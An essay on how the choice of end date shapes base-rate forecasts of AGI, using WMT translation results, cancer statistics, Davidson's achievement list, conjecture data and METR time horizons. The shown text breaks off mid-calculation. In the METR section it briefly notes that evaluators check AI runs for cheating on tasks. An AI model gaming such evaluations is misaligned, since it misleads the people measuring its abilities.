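Machine translation then got much better. The WMT organizers enter human translations alongside the machine ones, so the conference records show roughly how the two compared over time. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the rankings from expert error counts for 2022 to 2024.

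The organizers also publish their own findings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a quicker method in which professionals mark errors as minor or major, then give a score from 0 to 100. The organizers sort the entries into clusters, and those in the top cluster are statistically tied with the best entry. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, kept that method for most languages and deliberately chose harder texts. For 2026, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the standings from the ratings the conference released.

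| Year of the texts | How professionals judged | Result for human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Detailed error counts | First in 5 of 6 language pairs |
| 2024 | Detailed error counts | First in none of 3 |
| 2024 | Marked errors and a score | Top cluster in 7 of 11 |
| 2025 | Mostly marked errors and a score | Top cluster in 6 of 15 |
| 2026 | Marked errors and a score | Translation from scratch first overall |

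The two rows for 2024 give partly different results. For English to Spanish, the quicker method put the human translation in the top cluster, while the detailed error counts placed it eighth of 15. The organizers described the best machine translations for that pair as close to flawless, in a paper whose subtitle says that machine translation "is Not Solved Yet". Some of the difference arises because being first is harder than being in the top cluster, and the rest presumably comes from the method and the raters.

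In 2025 the strongest system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equaled or beat the human translation in 10 language pairs. The best system for translating English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged only 11.5 out of 100. A person could reasonably think the goal complete if they speak only large languages, or barely started if they speak Maasai.

The quality of human translation also varies, so it is not a fixed benchmark. Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of the human segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair and year. The 2025 organizers note that their translators were professionals but did not give the work the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets. According to Slator, a language-industry news site, Tom Kocmi, who leads the WMT findings, said in an interview that the translators also work under fatigue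 and time pressure and are not allowed to start from machine output. He considers claims of human parity unreliable.

In the 2026 results, the rank of post-edited translations depended heavily on how scores were averaged. People made these translations by correcting machine output, and the conference included them alongside translations from scratch. They came eighth, below six of the competing systems, when scores were averaged over segments, but second when scores were averaged over documents. Averaging by document gives speech much more weight, because a spoken document counts as one segment and a software document as up to 37. Translation from scratch came first either way, but Kanojia and colleagues warn that raters scored different systems on different subsets of the texts, and that human entries existed in only six of the sixteen language pairs they studied.

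Their comparisons on identical segments are more reliable. Their own entry, assembled automatically from the output of several models, was statistically tied with translation from scratch on software text and with post-edited translation on news. On speech it was 14 to 20 points behind, partly because the method of choosing among the models often passed over better candidates. Even so, a system can reach parity on software menus while remaining far from it on videos.

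A different judge can reverse the order. Kim, Park and Kim also built an automatic grader, and *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports its results for the same competition. The grader gave post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The researchers suggest that it may reward polish or penalize the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch.

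Translation quality has more than one dimension. According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machine translations are now more accurate than the human reference but clearly less fluent. On a balanced score, a human translation was level with two of the best systems. A novelist and a patent lawyer would weigh accuracy and fluency differently, so they would give different dates for when machines matched human translators.

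A coder who needs a single year for expert parity could defensibly choose the year when professional raters, reading whole documents, judge the best machine system at least as good as an ordinary professional translator in most of the language pairs tested. That rule gives 2025, a duration of 76 years. It is fragile because the organizers look for harder texts as the systems improve, and a system can pass one year and fail the next. If the rule required parity in every language pair tested, the goal would still be unmet.

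### Cancer has good statistics and no finish line

"Curing cancer" is another old goal a forecaster might want to include, and researchers measure progress toward it far more carefully than progress in translation. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* puts five-year survival in the United States at 70% for people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021, up from about half in the mid-1970s. These figures compare patients with similar people who don't have cancer. The age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 34% from its peak in 1991 to 2023. The society still expected about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

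Five-year survival can rise without any fall in the death rate, because survival is counted from diagnosis. If a tumor kills everyone who has it at age 72, five-year survival is zero when doctors find it from symptoms at 69 and 100% when a screening test finds it at 65. Screening also finds some tumors that would never have caused trouble, and counting the people who have them raises the survival rate. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) compared 20 types of tumor in the United States between 1950 and 1995 and found no correlation between how much a cancer's five-year survival had risen and how much its death rate had changed.

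Mortality avoids that problem but depends on more than treatment. When people stop smoking, fewer of them get lung cancer and the death rate falls, even if doctors are no better at curing it.

Neither series has a level at which cancer becomes "cured". Cancer is also many diseases, and five-year survival is about 95% for testicular cancer but 13% for pancreatic cancer. As with contact lenses, a coder could pick a threshold, such as half the 1991 death rate, which the country has not reached. But that probably isn't what someone who asked when we would cure cancer wanted to know.

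### Five end-date rules and their costs

The dates for machine translation came from different kinds of rules. A coder can use the same kinds to date other incremental goals, but each has a drawback.

| Rule | Date for machine translation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1954 | Ends the clock long before the thing is useful |
| First routine use | 1977 | Depends on the easiest niche anyone found |
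| Expert parity | 2025, or not yet | Needs a fair test, and the result can reverse |
| A share of adoption | Depends on the share of what | Measures price, habit and law as well as ability |
| An interval | 1977 to not yet | Gives no single duration |

The date of a first demonstration is the easiest to find, because its makers usually invited the press. But they also chose what to show. The Georgetown machine translation demonstration used sentences that suited its 250-word vocabulary. A rule that counts it as completing the goal would also count almost any working prototype.

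Routine use is a stricter test because people don't keep using something that doesn't work for them. The usability thresholds discussed earlier are a version of this rule. METEO met its users' needs in 1977 because those needs were so narrow. A coder who looks hard enough for a niche use will find an earlier completion date, so a well-studied technology may seem to have been completed sooner than an obscure one. Stating in advance how broad the use must be helps prevent this. Requiring "routine use by the general public on text of any kind" moves the date for machine translation from 1977 to around 2006.

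Expert parity is closest to what most people mean when they ask about matching human ability. It also takes the most work to apply properly, as the years of argument over Microsoft's claim show. The coder must name the experts, the raters, the texts and the statistical test. Most historical technologies never went through such a test, so a table that uses this rule may have very few rows.

Measuring adoption also requires judgment, because the coder has to decide what to count. Google said in 2016 that its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. A million human translators producing 3,000 words a day each would produce 3 billion. Machines were therefore already producing the great majority of the world's translated words, but much of this was text that nobody would have paid a person to translate. If the coder counts only paid work, the completion date must be later.

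If an adoption rule uses a share of a technology's *eventual* market, the coder can't apply it until growth has stopped, because nobody knows the eventual market before then. The table therefore covers mature technologies and omits those still spreading, including the ones taking longest.

Reporting an interval avoids giving a falsely precise year. However, the reader can't simply take a median, and a lazy coder can make every interval so wide that it is never wrong. An estimator can still use intervals, and reporting them lets coders keep goals they would otherwise discard.

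### How published studies chose

Researchers who study delays in innovation have faced the same choice, and their headline numbers make more sense once the end date is visible.

The best-known figure is that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 papers that measured delays in turning health research into treatments. Few of the papers were comparable, because they measured different things between different points. Three of the estimates came to 17 years, but they covered different stretches of the process, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Morris and colleagues concluded that researchers need to agree on models, definitions and measures before anyone can say much about how to shorten the delays.

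One of those three estimates, by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren in 2000, shows how the choice of adoption threshold can determine the estimate. They looked at nine medical procedures and found that use rose by an average of about 3.2 percentage points a year after the landmark study. They set the endpoint at 50% use, which takes 50/3.2, or 15.6 years, to reach at that rate. Adding the time needed to submit and publish the original research brings the total to about 17 years.

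At the same steady pace, an adoption threshold of 80% instead of 50% would give 25 years after the landmark study and about 26 in total. A threshold of 20% would give a total of about 7. Real adoption slows as it nears its ceiling, so the estimate for 80% is probably too low, but the 17-year figure clearly depends on the choice of 50% as the threshold.

Energy researchers have more complete records of sales and installed capacity. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Robert Gross and colleagues (2018) measured the time from invention to widespread commercial use. For a range of technologies that supply or use energy, this took from about 20 years to almost 70. They concluded that governments trying to cut emissions quickly should spread existing technologies as well as research new ones.

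*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson, 2016) covers an earlier period, the years of experiment and small-scale use before a technology takes off. It compares several possible markers for the start and end of this formative phase. A typical choice is to count from the first commercial use until about 2.5% of potential adopters have the technology, which is the sociologist Everett Rogers's cutoff for the earliest group of adopters. These phases typically lasted two decades or more.

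| Study | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, a review | Varies between papers | Varies between papers | Three estimates of 17 years, for different stretches |
| Gross and colleagues | Invention | Widespread commercial use | About 20 to almost 70 years |
| Bento and Wilson | First commercial use | Take-off, at around 2.5% of adopters | Typically two decades or more |

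Averaging these results would combine durations measured between different events. A technology that Bento and Wilson count as having finished its formative phase might need decades more to finish under the rule of Gross and colleagues. The two energy studies also start at different points, one at invention and the other at first sale, and years of laboratory work can come between the two. The measures differ because the studies were designed to answer different questions, and Bento and Wilson were not trying to measure how long a technology takes to become common.

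It is safest for a forecaster to use the study whose start and end points match the event being forecast. For an AGI forecast that uses Davidson's definition, the end point is something like matching experts at or below some cost. None of these studies measures that, though widespread commercial use at least implies that the technology was good enough and cheap enough for many buyers.

### Using a date known only to lie within an interval

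Medical statisticians often have to work with events that nobody saw. If a patient tests negative for an infection in March and positive in September, the patient caught it at some point between the two tests. The date of infection is interval-censored, meaning that it is known only to lie between two other dates. If the patient is still healthy at the last test, the date is right-censored, meaning that any infection must come later.

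We can use all of these cases to estimate the hazard rate, which here is the chance per year of completing a goal that is still unfinished, because each case is evidence about how long the wait usually is. The maximum likelihood estimate is the hazard rate that makes the whole set of observations most probable.

If three hypothetical goals each have a constant hazard rate *λ*, the chance that a given goal remains unfinished after *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

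- Goal A took exactly 20 years. It contributes *λ*e^(−20*λ*), the chance of lasting 20 years times the rate of finishing at that point.
- Goal B took somewhere between 30 and 70 years. It contributes e^(−30*λ*) − e^(−70*λ*), the chance of being unfinished at 30 years minus the chance of being unfinished at 70.
- Goal C is still unfinished after 50 years. It contributes e^(−50*λ*).

Multiplying the three contributions together gives:

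likelihood = *λ*e^(−100*λ*) × (1 − e^(−40*λ*))

This is largest when *λ* is about 0.017, or 1.7% a year. The median wait is the time at which e^(−*λt*) falls to one half, which is ln 2/*λ*, or about 41 years. A coder who handled goals B and C differently would get these medians:

| What the coder does | Estimated hazard rate | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps B as an interval and C as unfinished | 1.7% a year | 41 years |
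| Says B took 30 years, keeps C | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Says B took 50 years, keeps C | 1.7% | 42 years |
| Says B took 70 years, keeps C | 1.4% | 49 years |
| Leaves out B, keeps C | 1.4% | 49 years |
| Leaves out both B and C | 5.0% | 14 years |

By far the largest error comes from keeping only the goal with a clean date, which cuts the median to a third. Using the midpoint for B adds almost no error in this example, but it hides how uncertain the date was, and a goal like C has no midpoint. In practice, three goals are too few to support any of these medians, and a constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. The statistician Bruce Turnbull published a method in 1976 that doesn't need that assumption. It spreads each goal's probability over its interval, then repeatedly shifts weight toward the periods that best fit the other goals until the estimate stops changing.

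Both methods assume that every interval contains a true date that somebody could in principle have observed. The patient became infected on a particular day, and more frequent tests would have narrowed it down. For machine translation, however, a historian could spend years in the archives at Georgetown, Montreal and Google without learning whether the goal was completed in 1977 or 2006, because the disagreement is about what should count as completion.

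The coder can fix this by choosing a rule before writing down the interval. Under the rule "routine use by the general public", the date for translation is uncertain by a few years on either side of 2006, and an estimator can treat it as interval-censored. An interval from 1977 to "not yet" mixes several rules. It also ignores that a coder who prefers a strict rule for translation will probably want one for speech recognition and contact lenses too, which would move all their dates later together. It is better to calculate the statistic separately under each rule, applying that rule to every goal in the table, and to use intervals only for uncertainty about when a goal met the rule.

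## How end-date choices change the average

Davidson bases his estimates for ambitious technologies on a list of past achievements in science and engineering, which he says took a median of 75 years. The list is in a supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, which puts the mean at 78 years. The entries on the list end at very different kinds of event, so calculating a separate median for each kind shows how much the end dates affect the result.

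### Davidson's eleven achievements

The supplement's prose gives years for the achievements but no durations, so the durations in this table are a reconstruction. The prose has only ten entries, but the one on DNA has two end years. Counting it twice gives eleven durations, which reproduce both the median and the mean.

| Achievement | Start and end | Years | What had happened by the end year |
|---|---|---|---|
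| Atomic bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 | A first detonation |
| Theory of how DNA makes proteins | 1927–1957 | 30 | Biologists understood the basic relationship |
| Antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 | Most of today's classes were on the market |
| Flight | 1900–1969 | 69 | A Moon landing and the jumbo jet |
| Computers and the internet | 1945–2015 | 70 | More than 3 billion people were online |
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 | Physicists had a finished theory |
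| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 | The process was over |
| Periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 | Mendeleev had published his table |
| Reading and editing DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 | Fast sequencing, synthesis and gene editing |
| Solar power | 1881–2017 | 136 | 2.6% of the world's electricity |
| Steam power | 1712–1860 | 148 | 80% of US power |

The entries for the internet, electrification, solar power and steam power end at a level of adoption. Their median is 108 years, compared with 69 years for the other seven.

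Few of those seven entries end in binary milestones, though the atomic bomb does. The Moon landing has a known date, but Davidson pairs it with the jumbo jet as the end of the flight entry. Ending that entry with the Wright brothers would give 3 years instead of 69. The antibiotics entry ends at "most of today's classes", which is a chosen threshold. The standard model entry ends 42 years before physicists detected the model's last missing particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012.

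The entries also end at very different levels of adoption. The solar entry ends at 2.6% of the world's electricity, and the steam entry ends at 80% of US power. Solar power would not have an end date yet under the standard used for steam.

Three of the adoption entries have a worse problem: the invention already existed when they began. Somebody made a solar panel in 1881, a commercial steam engine was at work in 1712, and engineers built a general-purpose digital computer in 1945. These entries measure how long the inventions took to spread and leave out the time people took to achieve them. Davidson mentions that reviewers suggested a different reference class, the years from a technology's inception to its realization, such as from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing for computers. Counting from Babbage's designs in the 1830s to the machine of 1945 gives more than a century, all of it before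 Davidson's computer entry starts.

Removing these three entries lowers the mean from 78 years to 63 but the median only from 75 to 72. The median is the safer statistic for a list like this one because it doesn't depend on how long the longest cases were. But if the end dates record widespread use, the median still measures how long technologies took to spread rather than how long they took to invent. Davidson's definition of AGI depends on what software can do and at what cost, not on how many people use it, so the 69-year median fits it better. A forecaster who cares about AGI's effects on the economy might reasonably prefer the 108-year figure.

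Start dates can matter just as much. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes a study in which the writer Brian Potter had an AI model estimate when 166 inventions could first have appeared. About 64% of the inventions appeared within 50 years of the earliest *plausible* date, and 90% appeared within 50 years of the earliest date at which they would have been *straightforward*.

### What the two medians do to the forecast

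Since the median wait in Davidson's model is *N* − 1 years, medians of 69 and 108 years give *N* = 70 and *N* = 109. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been *n* = 70 failed years. For the *m* = 10 years from 2027 to 2036, the formula *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1) gives:

- with *N* = 70, 10/149, or 6.7%
- with *N* = 109, 10/188, or 5.3%

One median is more than half as long again as the other, yet the forecasts differ by only 1.4 percentage points. The reason is in the denominator, where *N* is added to 79 years that are the same for both forecasters. At the outset, when there were no failed years to add, the disagreement would have mattered more:

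| Median wait | Chance in the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (the atomic bomb) | 40% | 10.5% |
| 69 years (seven achievements) | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| 75 years (whole list) | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| 108 years (four adoption entries) | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 148 years (steam power) | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| 299 years (Davidson's central figure) | 3.2% | 2.6% |

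Failure has lowered the most optimistic forecasts the most, so the forecasts at the two ends of the list are now much closer together. The medians for the atomic bomb and steam power differ by a factor of ten, but their forecasts differ by a factor of only 2.4.

The choice of end date therefore distorts the durations a lot but the forecast from Davidson's model only a little. This doesn't hold for cruder methods. A forecaster who simply added the median duration to 1956 would expect AGI in 2025 using the seven achievements and in 2064 using the four adoption entries. Using a median duration as a forecast requires much more care about end dates than Davidson's model did.

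Even within the model, the choice of reference class matters more than the end dates, as Epoch AI points out in its guide. Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives probabilities from 0.9% to 5.6% for the same ten years.

### Standards that rise with progress

End dates also move while people are still working toward a goal. Speech recognition met DARPA's 1,000-word target in 1976, 24 years after the Bell Labs digit machine, but by then people wanted a machine that would understand anyone, on any subject, in a noisy room. If the end date is instead Siri's release in 2011, the goal took 59 years.

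Each improvement shows users what is still missing, so the standard for success is likely to rise for any technology that people use while it is getting better. This lengthens the durations of some technologies more than others. The Wright brothers' first flight still counts as a success even though it lasted only 12 seconds, but a reviewer today would reject a dictation program that worked for 12 seconds.

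People looking back can also replace a field's original goal with a bigger one. Engineers working on flight in 1900 wanted a machine that could stay in the air with a person on board, but Davidson's entry ends with people on the Moon. That fairly illustrates how far a field can get in a lifetime, which was the point of the list, but it doesn't measure how long the field took to reach its original goal.

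Rising standards affect the trial formula in a second way. If a forecaster makes the definition of AGI slightly harder whenever a system comes close to meeting it, the count of failed years keeps growing while the first-trial probability stays the same. The forecaster then treats each new failure as evidence about the old goal, which people may already have reached. Davidson lists this insensitivity to the definition as a weakness of his framework. His inputs rest on rough judgments about vague categories, so a slightly easier or harder definition might not change them. A forecaster can avoid the problem by writing down the definition with a date and choosing *N* again if the definition changes.

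### Gradual goals that look like failures

The outcome a table lists for a gradual goal depends on when someone compiles the table. In 1970, a coder would probably have listed machine translation as abandoned after 17 years, because the US government had recently given up on it. Neural networks would also have looked like failures at several points. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, traces today's language models to a 1943 model of the neuron and says people declared the idea dead many times in between.

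The end date for flying cars depends on which milestone counts as completion. Sempere's survey, *Some examples of technology timelines*, dates the first prototypes to 1926 or earlier and mentions companies that will sell a flying car to anyone with $100,000 and a pilot's license. It still groups flying cars with teleportation, among technologies that haven't arrived, which is sensible if the question is whether ordinary people have them. But under a first-demonstration rule, the goal was met about a century ago, and under an adoption rule, a coder could record it as either still open or failed.

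Self-driving cars are harder to classify because they are plainly succeeding. In 1987, Brooks saw a talk that showed one on a freeway outside Munich. In 2026 he rode in one in San Francisco, and it dropped him off at the wrong place. Waymo, the market leader there, has a license for about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. Counting from the Munich car, which already worked in some sense, the goal has been open for 39 years.

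Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between time scales. He estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically needs another twenty or more to spread, and that the technologies that reshaped the economy did so after more than fifty years of use at scale. These are one engineer's impressions, with examples chosen to fit. If they are even roughly right, someone compiling base rates could record the same technology as taking fifteen years or more than sixty, depending on the end date.

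Coding a goal as "failed" instead of "still open" doesn't change the yearly success rate, because the calculation includes the same 39 years without success either way, but it makes a large difference to the share of projects that succeed. Marking self-driving cars as a failure would lower the estimated chance of success for every ambitious project, including AGI, even though self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. The safest entry is "not complete under this rule by 2026", which makes no claim about the future.

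### Lists that favor whatever has a date

Someone who finds disputed end dates too messy to code may use only goals whose dates nobody disputes. Mathematics is the obvious source of such goals, because a proof is close to an ideal binary milestone.

AI Impacts used conjectures for this purpose. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for right-censored cases, to include the unsolved conjectures.

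Five imaginary conjectures illustrate the method. Mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 40, while three are still open at ages 30, 60 and 90. At year 10, one of the five is solved, which leaves 80% unsolved. The 30-year-old conjecture leaves the count after year 30 because its future is unknown. At year 40, one of the remaining three is solved, so the unsolved share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. A coder who kept only the solved conjectures would conclude that all conjectures are solved within 40 years.

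The unsolved share of the real conjectures halves about every 117 years. That means an unsolved conjecture has a 1 − 2^(−1/117) chance of being solved each year, or about 0.6%, which is the 1/170 that Davidson uses.

Even here, the list depends on which cases have dates and which cases people remember. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) started from a Wikipedia list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 because their exact years couldn't be established. Of the remaining 144, 60 were solved and 84 were open. The paper found a solution rate of about 1% a year, well above the 0.6% AI Impacts got from a similar kind of source.

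Hisano and Sornette checked an earlier magazine article that had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Readers had complained that the article left out unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette included them and estimated a 41% chance. No proof came by 2024, but one outcome is weak evidence about the method. Hisano and Sornette themselves concluded that there were too few data, and that conditions in mathematics were too changeable, for a meaningful answer.

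The number of new mathematical conjectures in the data grew by about 2% a year. In a growing field most problems are young, and a young problem that has already been solved must have been solved quickly, so a list of solved problems overrepresents short waits. If each problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, waits of length *t* occur in proportion to e^(−0.01*t*). Growth in the number of problems multiplies this by e^(−0.02*t*), because people posed fewer problems *t* years earlier. The solved list therefore follows e^(−0.03*t*), with an average of 1/0.03, or 33 years, when the true average is 100. Research in science and engineering has grown as well, so a list of completed technologies probably has some of the same bias.

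Other biases have the opposite effect. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many conjectures that lasted only a few years or decades, because people don't think a problem is worth listing until it has gone unsolved for a while. Bergal points out that especially hard conjectures may be more notable, and that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Nobody has measured these effects, so it is hard to say whether 1/170 is too high or too low for conjectures in general.

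The rate of 1/170 a year is certainly out of date as a guide to the next year of mathematics. At that rate, about one in a list of 84 open conjectures should be resolved every two years. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour, and ten days later Anthropic's Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI announced ten more advances on August 1, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians regard such results as a phase transition in what AI models can do in their subject. The 1/170 rate and all the durations in Davidson's list come from a period when people did the work.

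Davidson includes conjectures because AGI might need a single deep insight, such as a new algorithm. Used alone, this class gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 from the start of 2021, or 4.0% for 2027–2036 after six more years without AGI. Of his four classes, he rates this one as having the best data and the lowest relevance.

The features that make the conjecture data good also make conjectures unlike AGI. Each problem has a fixed statement, a known author and a proof that other people can check, and the field has produced well over a hundred such cases. AGI has a disputed definition and no agreed judge of whether it has been achieved. A forecaster who weighted each class by the quality of its data would therefore rely mostly on the cases least like AGI. Davidson weights by relevance instead, which means relying on a list of eleven achievements with all the defects described above. I am not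 comfortable with either approach, but I would rather a forecaster make that trade-off openly than hide it.

### Davidson's adjustments for ambition and selection

Davidson offers the eleven achievements in *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* as an intuition pump, not a sample, and says that data on how often ambitious scientific fields succeed would have been ideal. He takes a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50 as the naive reading of the list, and uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker achievements.

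His cautious estimate of 1/300 allows for several ways AGI may differ from the technologies on the list. AGI may be more ambitious than any of them. It may consist of thousands of specialized systems, and covering every human task that way could take several breakthroughs and more than a century. Researchers may also do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal set decades in advance, in which case AI research could produce something transformative that isn't AGI.

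The remaining difference is that Davidson picked the achievements because they had succeeded. He divides the first-trial probability by three to allow for this selection. He might have divided by more, but AGI looks somewhat like the successes. Researchers have kept working on it for decades, which they probably wouldn't have done if the field were making no progress, and most experts think it is feasible.

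Undoing the division by three takes 1/300 back to 1/100, the cautious end of the naive range. So the arguments about ambition, though serious, seem to have changed the estimate rather little. Davidson admits that the numbers are extremely rough, and says the resulting 25% chance of success within a century "feels roughly right".

The list needs some correction for selection because it includes only goals that were eventually achieved, so it overstates the chance of soon reaching a goal that people have already pursued for a long time. Six of the eleven achievements took longer than 70 years, and two of those six were complete by year 80. Taken literally, these figures give AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving between 2027 and 2036, about five times what the trial formula gives.

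Countries' attempts to build nuclear weapons offer a rough check on the factor of three, because success has a clear date and the failures are on record. The nine successful programs took an average of 14 years. *Some examples of technology timelines* also counts 19 that failed after an average of 20 years, leaving out six countries with uncertain histories. Including the failures gives nine bombs in 506 years of effort, or one every 56 years, so ignoring them makes the yearly rate look four times too high. The comparison is loose because most of these countries already knew that a bomb was possible, and some gave up for political reasons. Still, the growth of mathematics produced a correction of about the same size, with an average of 33 years on the solved list when the true average was 100.

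These adjustments affect the forecast more than the choice of end date does. Using the list's mean of 78 years as the median gives a 6.3% chance of AGI in 2027–2036, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 2.6%. Choosing between achievement and adoption as the end date changed the chance only from 6.7% to 5.3%.

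## Forecasting a gradual goal from its trend

Davidson's formula counts each of the seventy years from 1957 to 2026 as one failure, no matter how much AI systems improved that year. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300, the median remaining wait for AGI is 369 years, and one more year without AGI will raise it to 370. It is odd for the estimated wait to grow after a year in which AI systems got much better.

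### The question Davidson set aside

Davidson deliberately sets aside the question "what percentage of the way are we to developing AGI?" He offers his result as a prior, a starting probability for readers to adjust with other evidence. For example, he says that someone who thinks we can measure how far away AGI is and how fast we are approaching it might conclude that AGI by 2036 is very unlikely. Since 2021, such measurements have mostly led forecasters to raise their estimates of that probability instead.

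His multi-step version has the same gap, because it assumes nothing about how many steps researchers had completed by 2020. Someone who knew that nine of the ten steps were done should be far more hopeful than someone who knew that only one was, but the model gives both the same forecast.

Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked a dozen or so experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, and most of the researchers had noticed no acceleration. At those rates the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away.

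Progress since then has been much faster. At the surveyed pace, progress from 2012 to 2026 should have covered another 4% to 7% of the distance. That is hard to reconcile with machine translations that professionals rate as equal to human ones in several languages. Hanson asked experts a sensible question, but the method had three weaknesses.

One problem was that the estimates had no shared unit. Each researcher had a private sense of what "10% of the way" meant, and nobody could check it. Another problem was that the researchers described the past of separate subfields, and a subfield's own history gave little warning of a method from outside. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data then took over many of those subfields at once, starting with image recognition in the autumn of 2012.

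The third weakness was assuming linear progress, since the survey answers are consistent with both linear and exponential growth. Suppose a subfield went from 5% to 10% of human-level ability in twenty years. If it keeps gaining five points every twenty years, it will need another 360 years to reach human level. If its ability doubles every twenty years, it will need only 3.3 more doublings, or about 66 years.

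### Growth to a threshold

The doubling calculation works for any quantity that grows by a steady percentage. If the quantity is now at level *L*, the goal counts as achieved at threshold *A*, and the doubling time is *D*, then:

time to threshold = log₂(*A*/*L*) × *D*

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. Real progress is uneven, so a more careful model adds noise. Measure progress in doublings, let it rise by *μ* = 1/*D* a year on average, and add a random disturbance with a standard deviation of *σ* doublings over a year. Mathematicians call this Brownian motion with drift. If the goal is *a* doublings away, the time at which progress first reaches it follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, whose density is:

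*f*(*t*) = *a*/(*σ*√(2π*t*³)) × exp(−(*a* − *μt*)²/(2*σ*²*t*))

The average arrival time is *a*/*μ*, the same as without noise, and the variance is *aσ*²/*μ*³.

For an invented example, take a goal ten doublings away, with one doubling every ten years on average and *σ* = 0.3. The average wait is 100 years, with a standard deviation of 30, and the median is about 96. Davidson's formula gives the same median with *N* = 97, yet the two models disagree about almost every individual year:

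| Years without success | Chance next year, 1/(*N* + *n*) | Chance next year, threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Practically zero |
| 25 | 0.8% | Less than one in a million |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 75 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 0.4% | 4.4% |

In the threshold model, the hazard rate starts near zero because the quantity is too far from the threshold to reach it soon, even with any plausible run of luck. The rate rises as the quantity approaches the threshold and eventually levels off near *μ*²/(2*σ*²), which is 5.6% a year here. In Davidson's model, the hazard rate only falls, because each failure is evidence that the goal is harder than the forecaster thought.

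The table still assumes that the forecaster knows only how many years have passed. Someone who also knows the quantity's current level can forecast much better. If it has doubled nine times after 75 years, one doubling remains and the average wait is ten years. If it has doubled only five times, the average wait is fifty years. Davidson's formula gives a 0.6% chance of reaching the goal in the next year in both cases.

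All of this depends on having a quantity worth measuring.

### METR's time horizon

For AI, the most widely used candidate is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

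METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, asks them to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Then it fits a curve relating success to task length. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

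When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

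In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted that record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR didn't use an S-shaped curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where it will level off.

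In January 2026 METR revised the measure, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models were the same, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

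A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. With a doubling time of 129 days, close to the revised figure, we can calculate when the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours or a working year of 2,000:

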